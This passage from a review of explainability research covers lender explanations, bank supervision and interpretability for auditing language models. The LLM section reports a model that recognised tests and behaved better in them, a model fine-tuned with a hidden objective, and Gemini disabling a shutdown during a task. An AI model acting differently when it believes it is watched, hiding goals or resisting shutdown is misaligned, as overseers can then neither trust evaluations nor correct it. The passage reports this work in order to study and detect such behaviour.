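In Blattner and colleagues' game, the summary is always correct, but a real regulator can't assume this. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in a model, from adversarial ones, in which the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. In an adversarial setting, the provider can shape the explanations it gives.

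An examiner will find it hard to object to the lender's explanation of a decision, because a complicated model usually has no single true reason for it. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. An examiner can rule out explanations that contradict the model, but can't show that any one of the rest is the correct one, even with access to the lender's code and training data.

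The examiner needs to be able to submit cases to the model and see its decisions even to check that an explanation agrees with the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that this access makes the explanations redundant, because the examiner can test the model directly for whatever matters, such as unequal approval rates.

An examiner without such access might collect the decisions and explanations that a lender has already issued and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many would be needed. In their definition, a local explanation consists of a region R_x around a person x and a simple rule g_x that is supposed to match the model f for everyone in the region. Anchors have this form, with a rule that gives everyone in the region the same decision. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for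 whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(x)=\Pr\left[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\right]$$

The auditor receives a random sample of people, each with a decision and an explanation, and wants to estimate how many explanations have an error above some limit. To judge one person's explanation, the auditor needs to see other people in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample size needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region. If every region contains one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 50,000 will include about 50 people from each. If a region contains one in a billion, the auditor will almost certainly find nobody else there.

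Regions that small can occur with ordinary numbers of features. In one constructed example, all the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a linear rule in a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is fewer than one person in a billion.

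Data on loan applicants don't lie on spheres, and the lower limit on the sample size is a worst case that holds only for some models and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that an auditor can check anchors when the data have few features. Their results also don't cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a rule. Even so, a consumer group that collected refusal letters could seldom be sure that the explanations were true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think more access to the model is the only solution, and add that an explanation can pass their test and still mislead.

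The kind of targeted explanation that Blattner and colleagues describe avoids much of this difficulty. The regulator chooses the variables and the type of regression, so only one answer is correct for a given set of applicants. The explanation also describes averages over all applicants, which take far less data to check. In the invented example, 10,000 randomly chosen applicants would be enough to estimate the effect of a home-equity line on the average score to within about half a point. But the regulator has to obtain the model's real scores and calculate the summary itself. This makes the approach much like the direct tests that Bordt and colleagues recommend, which they say may resemble explanation methods but must be under the examiner's control.

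### What financial supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors deal with these questions mainly through guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or misused. The 2011 US guidance recommended "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by independent experts with enough influence to change it. In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) considered explanations well suited to this approach because banks could combine several individually inconclusive tests.

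On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies jointly replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the idea of effective challenge but covers explanations only briefly. Where evaluating the theory behind a model is impractical, a bank may use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others. The agencies don't specify what such a measure has to show, so a bank could choose a general summary that misses the risk in question.

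The guidance is also weak as a requirement. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they may act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It covers conventional machine learning but not generative AI or AI agents. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies planned to ask for public input on AI models, including those two kinds. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the agencies also withdrew older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

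A bank's own validators do most of this work, in a more cooperative setting than an outside regulator has. That changes when the bank buys a model and the seller withholds the code or data. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect the bank to understand how the model is designed and to monitor its results.

The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In July 2025 it revised its guide to internal models, which include the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Its press release (ECB, 2025) lists a clarification on machine learning among the main changes. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025), the aim is for models that use machine learning to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. Blattner and colleagues make a similar comparison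 between simple and complex models, but they measure performance by the regulator's aims as well as the lender's.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper that gives its authors' own views, reviews guidance from several countries. It finds that most of this guidance never mentions explainability, although banks could hardly meet its documentation and validation requirements without it. The paper also notes that a model that is hard to explain tends to get a higher risk rating, which brings stricter requirements that are harder for it to meet. The international association of insurance supervisors was more specific in 2025. It suggested that insurers could make the use of a complex system conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME, and consider a simpler model if the risk is high or the tools are too limited.

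Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use some models that are hard to explain if the models perform better and the banks manage the risks. When such models determine capital requirements, the researchers suggest allowing them only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a floor below which a model cannot push the requirement. A floor limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, even if nobody knows why it does, but it does not protect applicants whom the model wrongly refuses.

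## Judging the risks of a large language model from its internals

A bank regulator can usually say what might be wrong with a credit model and choose a few variables that would show it. This is much harder for a large language model, which accepts almost any text and replies with text or actions on a computer. Developers, outside evaluators and governments want to know whether such a model would deceive its users, help someone build a weapon or resist a shutdown. They also worry about dangerous tendencies that nobody has thought to test for.

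The usual way to judge a model's risks is to put it in invented situations and count how often it behaves badly. In 2025 this stopped working for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with the developers' intentions) unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, attributes this to the model's skill at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. The score therefore revealed little about how the model would behave when it did not recognise a situation as a test.

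A developer can record a model's answers and every number the model computes on the way to them. Mechanistic interpretability research uses these internal numbers to explain the model's behaviour. Much of the recent work relies on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which fall under concept-based explanations, the most common topic in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 617 papers.

### Turning the need into a loss

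A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it represents a token by an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) sets out two assumptions behind SAEs. The first is that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for whatever the text is about. The second is that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the directions overlap and each number responds to several unrelated things. If both are true, reading the numbers one at a time reveals little.

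An SAE rewrites an activation x as a much longer list z(x), in which each entry is the strength of one feature, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$z(x)=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad\qquad \hat x=z(x)\,W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The W and b terms are adjustable numbers, and σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the numbers to make this loss as small as possible:

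$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{\|x-\hat x\|_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\|z(x)\|_0}_{\text{number of active features}}$$

The reconstruction error is a proxy for faithfulness, since features that rebuild the activation well can't have left out much of it. The number of active features is a proxy for readability, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Jørgensen and Hansen use SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which only about ten are active on a typical token, few enough for a person to look through. Another language model usually labels the features by reading the texts that activate each one most and describing what those texts have in common.

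Evaluators want to know whether a model has a dangerous tendency. Researchers turned this into the question of which concepts the model is using, and then into a search for features that can reconstruct each of the model's activations from just a few of them. A computer can carry out that search, but the two terms of its loss, reconstruction error and sparsity, don't depend on whether a feature matters for safety.

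For example, let λ be 1, and suppose a feature for question marks is active on one token in 50 and reduces the reconstruction error by 3 each time. It lowers the average loss by (3 − 1) / 50 = 0.04. Suppose a feature for planning to deceive the user reduces the error by 30, but on only one token in a million. It lowers the average loss by 0.000029, so the question-mark feature lowers it nearly 1,400 times as much. An SAE has a limited number of features, so training will tend to use them for common concepts before rare ones. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise expect the reconstruction error to favour frequent topics.

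The sparsity term can also cause feature absorption, in which a feature stays off for some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a model represents every lie by one direction and adds another direction when the lie flatters the user. An evaluator would like a "lying" feature that is active for all lies, but a flattering lie would then activate two features and add 2λ to the loss. The SAE could reconstruct the same activation from a single "flattering lie" feature whose direction is the sum of the two, which adds only λ. The loss is therefore lower if the lying feature stays off for flattering lies.

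A lower loss doesn't guarantee more readable features either. The sparsity term is the same whether 100 features are each active on 2 per cent of tokens, or ten are each active on 20 per cent and the rest are never active. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that features active on a large share of tokens often seemed to have no clear meaning. They added a penalty that removed most of these features. Reconstruction became slightly worse, but the features, weighted by how often each was active, were on average at least as easy to interpret.

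Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now think they measured progress the wrong way. They had tried to improve the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been a major success, but they could not say what a smaller but nonzero error would allow anyone to do.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, they should help with some task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose detecting harmful requests, and compared SAEs with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. They expected a detector that used only a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

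They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including harmful requests that looked harmless and vice versa. The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 0.999. No single SAE feature fit even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features did, but it performed distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

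In another experiment, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score by only about 0.002 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had discarded information about harmful intent that the loss did not reflect, and that information mattered most when the prompts were new.

SAEs did help the researchers clean their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers fixed this before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. They think they might have missed the problem if they had used only a probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compares SAEs with simpler methods across many datasets, reports that the simpler methods could find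 such flaws about as well.

SAEs can also be used for steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its activations. For example, a researcher might add the direction of a "baseball" feature to the activations and check whether the model starts to write about baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two small models from Google's Gemma family, using 500 concepts for each layer studied. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a good answer that leaves out the concept scores zero. The paper also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a passage.

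| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

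SAE features chosen by their labels performed far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, and detected concepts less well than a program that counts words. The table also shows that a method can detect concepts well without steering well. The linear probe was among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

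Wu and colleagues blamed part of the SAEs' poor performance on their labels, which tended to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by matching features to the tags that people put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They removed features with little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. For several of the forums, steering then worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

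This correction is substantial, but its use to an evaluator is limited. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for concepts that the SAE had captured well, whereas an evaluator starts with a concern, such as deception, and needs a good feature for it. As they point out, prompting is also an odd method to compare with steering, because developers train models to follow instructions. Steering is mainly useful to evaluators for checking that a feature has the effect its label describes, rather than for making a model talk about a topic such as baseball.

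*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests whether methods can find where a model stores a given piece of information. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, some part of its activations should record the carry. The researchers also run the model on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and copy the values of the suspected features from that run into the first. If those features hold the carry and nothing else, the answer changes from 42 to 32.

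The table gives the percentage of such swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over the layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Information | Directions learned from labelled examples | Individual numbers | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
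| Carried one | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The SAE features did worse than the individual numbers on all three tasks. The comparison is fair because a program selected the relevant ones of each kind in the same way, using labelled examples. No method did well on the carried one, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not carry at all or may not store the carry as a direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that did not assume straight directions.

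### Looking for a problem nobody has named

All these tests begin with a concept that the researchers have already chosen. They could train a linear probe for harmful requests because they had thousands of labeled examples, but nobody can label examples of a tendency that nobody suspects. An SAE needs no labels, so it is closer to a regulator's general summary than to a targeted explanation. Comparing the two methods on known concepts therefore gives the probe an advantage that it would not have with unsuspected tendencies, which evaluators worry about most.

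In 2025, Anthropic researchers designed a test closer to that situation. Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden objective, and other researchers, who did not know the objective, practised trying to uncover it. Google DeepMind's essay describes this task as fundamentally about understanding what is going on inside a model, and lists the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. Success is also easy to judge, because the people who planted the objective know the correct answer.

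The essay also points out that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, because the searchers received a set of documents that included a small fraction of obviously suspicious ones from the fine-tuning. Such a search might not work on a goal that had emerged unplanned during ordinary training. A test on one model with a planted goal also can't show how often the same methods would raise a false alarm about a model that has none.

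The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved a real model and a problem that nobody had planted. A team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for the model's awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent.

The audit is good evidence that the original figure of 0 per cent was unreliable, but weaker evidence for the figure of 8 per cent. The subtracted direction might have included something besides awareness of tests, and removing that might have caused the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers don't think this happened, but consider it an important possibility to check. The result also depends on the choice of direction, since subtracting several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave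 worse.

According to the essay, SAEs did not beat the steering direction from one pair of prompts in this audit, although a year earlier its writers would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. The writers still rate SAEs highly for discovery. For example, researchers using SAEs to study invented facts came across features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew about. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about unknown subjects or say that it didn't know the answer to an easy question.

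### Tying the research to a use

After these results, Google DeepMind's team gave up its aim of fully reverse-engineering networks and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A project starts from a goal that would make future AI safer, such as identifying hidden objectives in powerful systems. The researchers then choose a proxy task, such as finding a planted objective, on which they can measure success with today's models and which should track progress towards the goal. A proxy is good, according to the essay, if success at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

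They then start with the methods that take the least effort. In one study, researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would soon be shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. But its written reasoning showed confusion about whether the maths or the shutdown had priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

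The team leaves room for curiosity but tries to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks. After that, a researcher should make a prediction that is testable without interpretability concepts. For instance, the label on an SAE feature is weaker evidence that it represents test awareness than a finding that steering with a test-awareness direction changes how often a model resorts to blackmail.

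A proxy task is itself a formal criterion, so a method can do well on it without meeting the practical need, as with the SAE loss. The essay gives the example of a lie detector that catches models only when they openly state an intention to lie. It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. But a proxy task's failures are easier to notice, because the task concerns behaviour that people already have reasons to care about, while a reconstruction error of a given size has no such meaning.

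Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a standard for the whole field. They call a piece of interpretability research actionable if its findings guide actions towards some aim outside interpretability, and they rate it on two dimensions:

- Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" rates low, and exact instructions rate high.
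- Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action has useful results. An untested suggestion rates low, and a systematic evaluation rates high.

Finding a feature labeled "deception" would rate low on both concreteness and validation. A proposal to block a model's release whenever this feature is active in a certain share of test conversations would be concrete but unvalidated. To validate it, someone would have to show that the rule catches deceptive models, doesn't block honest ones and works better than questioning the model. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, not just with each other. They give Anthropic's use of internal activations in its 2025 audit as an example that rates high on both dimensions.

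Orgad and colleagues define actions as decisions that people would not have taken without the finding. This definition fits some safety decisions awkwardly. If a developer thoroughly searched a model's internals, found nothing dangerous and released the model as planned, the search would not have changed any decision, even though a government might want such an all-clear if it were reliable. Orgad and colleagues do count better-calibrated trust as a benefit, which covers part of this case.

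Regulators would need credible evidence that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Orgad and colleagues consider the problem of producing such evidence largely unsolved, even for models whose internals are public. Most methods also require access to a model's internals, which the companies with the most powerful models often keep private. So an outside evaluator may have to rely on the developer's account, as an examiner without access to a lender's model does.

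### The case for patience

Some researchers think the field is giving up on deeper understanding too early. Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still aim to fully understand how neural networks work, because this would make it much easier to find out what is really going on in them. Gao points to steady progress in isolating small parts of a network that account for its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is still pursuing mechanistic explanations as a way to detect misalignment, an approach *Returning to ARC* calls "an ambitious bet".

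The argument from history is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. David Bau defends curiosity-driven research on these grounds, and a commenter on Google DeepMind's essay asks readers to imagine Darwin trying to predict, before he had a theory of evolution, how it would change the world. In AI, a 2021 study that described some layers of language models as a kind of memory proposed no specific action, but later researchers drew on it to develop ways of editing what a model has learned. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for other networks.

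These examples show that research without an immediate use can pay off, but mostly by making models more capable or easier to modify. They are weaker evidence that such research will reveal dangerous tendencies in time. Orgad and colleagues don't ask all research to be immediately useful, and Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many should.

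The claim that early tests of usefulness can mislead has better support. AxBench seemed to show that SAEs were very poor at steering, but about a year later Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results, largely by labelling and selecting features differently. Smith and colleagues are also unsure what their experiment shows. The SAE may have failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no single concept for it, in which case even a perfect SAE would have done worse than the probe. They now doubt their original reason for expecting SAEs to do better.

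They put more weight on the overall pattern. Other researchers had found SAEs similarly weak at steering models, removing knowledge from them and detecting deception. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they clearly outperform other methods. This is a fair reason to spend less on SAEs, as Google DeepMind has done. It is weaker evidence about their value for finding unsuspected problems, because most of those tasks had a known target. A more direct test would give some teams SAEs and others only simpler tools, and ask them to examine a set of models without telling them which ones, if any, had a planted objective.

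## How researchers choose their criteria, and proposals for deriving them from use

Moshkovitz and colleagues think that researchers working on explanations often develop methods first and set objectives later, as Google DeepMind did in its work on sparse autoencoders. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024.

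| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as finding errors in a model | 76% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new way to evaluate explanations | 17% |
| Give a formal definition of the objective | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |
| Simulate a user study | 4% |

At least 65 per cent of the papers therefore claim a practical benefit without a user study. Such a benefit can be real, for example if an engineer uses an explanation to find a faulty feature, removes it and measures the gain in accuracy. But this kind of measurement cannot show that an explanation helps a doctor or a loan applicant. The faithfulness figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because two papers may use scores that rank the same explanations in opposite order.

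The survey's language model recorded what the papers claim and did not assess whether the claims are true. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 70 and 96 per cent. Errors matter most for rare features. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in ten, it could report 11 per cent when almost no paper had the feature. User studies are hard to mistake for something else, though, and the share of papers with one was between 9 and 11 per cent at every conference.

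The 11 per cent figure for formal definitions is more doubtful. The model classified papers by whether they formally defined what "interpretability or explainability entails". A paper could give an exact formula for the nearest counterfactual without offering such a definition, so more than 11 per cent may have had a precise objective. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

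Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen (44.1 per cent) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, but 26 (76.5 per cent) said the method had helped them moderately or significantly, so at least seven people gave both answers.

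Those seven may have been right, since someone who uses an explanation to find a corrupted column of data doesn't need a quality score to know that it helped. But the most common check was to compare explanations with expert knowledge, which favours explanations that make a model look sensible. An account of the pneumonia model that left out asthma would have passed this check more easily than an accurate one. Moshkovitz and colleagues admit that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond. About 70 per cent of the respondents were academics, so the results are also a poor guide to what companies do.

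### Why criteria without users are attractive

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. They found that explanations mostly went to the engineers who built the models, who used them to look for faults, and seldom to the people the models affected.

They also list eight uses of explanations and the criterion the organisations used in each case to compare explanations. All eight criteria were mathematical. In three cases the readers were loan officers, insurance analysts or content moderators, and the criterion was completeness, which requires the numbers assigned to the features to add up to the difference between the model's score and a reference value. Exact SHAP values always meet this criterion, so it cannot show whether they help a loan officer.

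The needs practitioners described were less clear-cut. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. Many saw interpretability as something model builders negotiate with domain experts and users, often over several rounds of meetings. A data scientist in healthcare said that doctors had five things they always looked at, and that a list of the ten most important features was not very useful if the doctors couldn't act on them. Another tried LIME and got very different results on each run.

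Researchers prefer criteria that need no users because a program can compute a formal score for many methods on public data, and reviewers can compare the result with earlier papers. A user study costs money and takes time, so it usually covers only a few methods, and it may find that none of them helps. Researchers can also choose from many formal scores, and Haufe and colleagues note that developers can make their own method look particularly faithful by choosing a score that suits it.

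There is little direct evidence about these incentives. Moshkovitz and colleagues call their own remark about the cost of user studies anecdotal. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop with 33 participants from companies, non-profits and universities. One participant from a financial institution said that data scientists "optimize their career" and turn to explainability only when they have to. The workshop also found no consensus on how to evaluate an explanation, so a team that wanted to test one with users would have had to design its own test.

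### Deciding what "relies on" means

Several researchers have proposed deriving criteria from how an explanation will be used instead. An invented example makes their proposals easier to compare. A hospital is considering a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Staff use a portable scanner for patients too ill to move, and it prints a small label in the corner of each image. These patients have pneumonia more often than others, so a model could do well on past images by reading the label. The hospital wants to know whether the model relies on it. The problem is realistic, and Haufe and colleagues cite a study in which a watermark on images played the same role.

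The typology in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, by Suresh and colleagues, helps to show that the hospital's question is really several questions. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives, including improving a model, complying with rules, deciding how to use its output and contesting a decision. At the bottom are five tasks, and three of them fit this case:

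- Understand what information the model uses: does the score ever change when someone removes the label?
- Understand the influence of different factors: how much does the score change?
- Detect mistaken behaviour: does the label lead the model to wrong diagnoses?

A programmer can turn the second question into a formula. If x⁺ is an image with the label and x⁻ is the same image without it, the average effect of the label is

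$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x^{+})-f(x^{-})\right]$$

The hospital still has to decide how large an effect is acceptable, and whether an average is enough, since the label might raise some scores and lower others. The typology cannot answer these questions, and it deliberately leaves out explanation methods, but it does separate what people need from what they know. A radiographer with no training in machine learning may suspect the label before any developer does, because radiographers know which patients the portable scanner is for. Suresh and colleagues tested the typology on 58 papers and found that it could describe the needs in them, but this does not show that researchers who use it choose better criteria.

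Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that turns what people want from a system into statements developers can check, offers a more detailed specification. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, classify explanations by three properties:

- Source: whether the explanation comes from the process that made the decision or from an outside reconstruction of it.
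- Depth: whether it covers only how the model uses its inputs, or also how the model came to be that way through training.
- Scope: whether it justifies particular decisions or teaches people about the model more generally.

A heatmap that highlights the label on one X-ray shows which part of the image mattered, but not how it mattered or what in the training data caused this. Such a specification would therefore let the hospital reject heatmaps as insufficient before buying anything. Sheh and Monteath also argue that explanations reconstructed from outside the model have limited relevance for correcting a fault. This seems too strict here, because removing the label and running the model again measures the label's effect directly without any view of the model's internals. Sheh and Monteath support their categories with examples rather than experiments.

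*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) goes further and builds quality into the definition of an explanation. Information counts as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. The hospital would have to name the group, perhaps its radiologists, and the goal, perhaps deciding whether to buy. It could then measure understanding by asking radiologists, before and after they see the explanation, which scores would change without the label.

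Provable correctness is harder to achieve. A developer can prove what the network computes for a given image, but nobody has a provably correct account of why portable scans and pneumonia go together in this hospital. Leue and colleagues acknowledge that models of a system's surroundings are a problem for their requirement. They support their definition with two scenarios in which a traffic system gives explanations to a commuter and an ambulance driver. The scenarios illustrate the requirements, but because they are invented, they cannot show that systems meeting those requirements would help anyone.

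A head of machine learning interviewed by Hong and colleagues described a criterion that came from use. She realised that users' expectations about a model were often simple, such as that a better exam result should never count against an applicant. Her team could build this into the model as a mathematical constraint and guarantee it. She thought users then trusted the model more and understood it better. This is one person's account, but it shows that a conversation about expectations can lead directly to a formal criterion when the expectation is simple enough.

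### Building cases with known answers

Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers first find out what information people need, then define a formal problem, and only then look for a method that solves it. Researchers would then analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and leave qualities such as robustness until last. Haufe and colleagues give LIME as an example of the opposite order. Its inventors didn't define which features it should highlight, so "importance" meant whatever the program computed.

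To define the problem, the hospital has to decide which uses of the label are harmful. Portable scans might also be darker than others, and a model could use the label as a suppressor variable to correct for this. Removing only the label would then change the score, but retaking the whole image on the other scanner would not. The hospital should worry about a model that treats the label as a sign of pneumonia, but it may want to keep one that uses the label to correct for brightness. The statistical association property cannot distinguish these two models, because the label is associated with pneumonia in this hospital however the model uses it.

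A researcher could create data with known answers by printing a label on ordinary X-rays. In one training set the label would appear mainly on images of pneumonia, and in another it would appear at random. A good explanation method should highlight the label for models that learned to use it from the first set, but not for models trained on the second. However, the researcher knows for certain only how the label relates to the disease in the data. A model trained on the first set might still ignore the label, so the researcher also has to remove it from test images and check whether the model's scores change.

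This approach has been good at exposing faults, such as the importance that SHAP and LIME give to suppressor variables. It has also produced some fixes, including Pattern, a method for linear models that scores each feature by its own relationship with the model's output. In the earlier example of the biased ability test, Pattern would give the applicant's sex a score of zero, because the model's output is unrelated to sex. Versions for more complex models have done better than older methods on artificial benchmarks.

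Haufe and colleagues accept that artificial data can only partly validate a method, because no dataset covers every real situation. They also say researchers cannot readily prove that a formal problem matches what people wanted, and recommend that teams from several professions agree on it. For the hospital, radiologists and developers would have to agree on what counts as harmful reliance before any benchmark could help them.

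### Simulated users

A method may pass such a benchmark and still produce explanations from which nobody can answer the hospital's question. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose to check this with a program before recruiting any people. For the scanner label, the procedure would be:

1. Train many models, some of which rely on the label and some of which do not.
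2. For each model, gather what a participant in a user study would see: a set of images, the model's scores and the explanations.
3. Train a second program, the simulated user, to tell from this material whether a model relies on the label.
4. Test the simulated user on new models, once with each type of explanation and once with none.

If the simulated user does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation probably contains little that would help a person with this task.

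Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with real people on three tasks. When the task was to predict a model's output, LIME helped both the simulated user and the participants in an earlier study more than Anchors did. For the other two tasks, they ran their own online studies with 80 participants each. In one, participants judged whether increasing a particular feature would raise the model's score. In the other, they judged whether a model's training data contained a certain fault, in which the recorded age of a tenth of the people with high incomes had been replaced with the average age, 38. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the simulated user at its largest setting. GAM stands for generalised additive model, which people can read one feature at a time.

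| Explanation | Effect of a feature: program | Effect of a feature: people | Faulty data: program | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100 | 69 | 76 | 48 |
| SHAP | 65 | 41 | 100 | 67 |
| GAM | 64 | 46 | 100 | 64 |
| None | 60 | 49 | 67 | 41 |

Only LIME clearly helped people with the first of these tasks, and only SHAP and GAM clearly helped with the second. A general ranking of explanation methods would therefore have misled anyone with one of these needs. SHAP's poor result on the first task also fits Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that SHAP values poorly predict whether a score will rise or fall.

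The programs identified the right explanations for people but were much more accurate than the people. Even with SHAP, participants misjudged a third of the datasets, while the program made no mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore want simulated users to narrow the options for a user study rather than replace it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI (2022)*, a survey of user studies, agrees that replacing people is not yet realistic, partly because the simulations leave out cognitive biases.

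In the faulty data, an age of exactly 38 reveals something about a person's income, much as the scanner label reveals something about a patient's health. The simulated user's accuracy with SHAP was 63 per cent when it saw one case from each model, 84 per cent with ten cases and almost 100 per cent with a hundred. A hospital that looked at only a few heatmaps might likewise miss that a model relies on the label.

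The hospital would still have to choose which faults to build into the test models. A simulated user trained to recognise when a model relies on a label may not detect that another model relies on the rails of a hospital bed. The simulated user also learns from examples that come with correct answers, and a radiologist inspecting a new model has few or no such examples.

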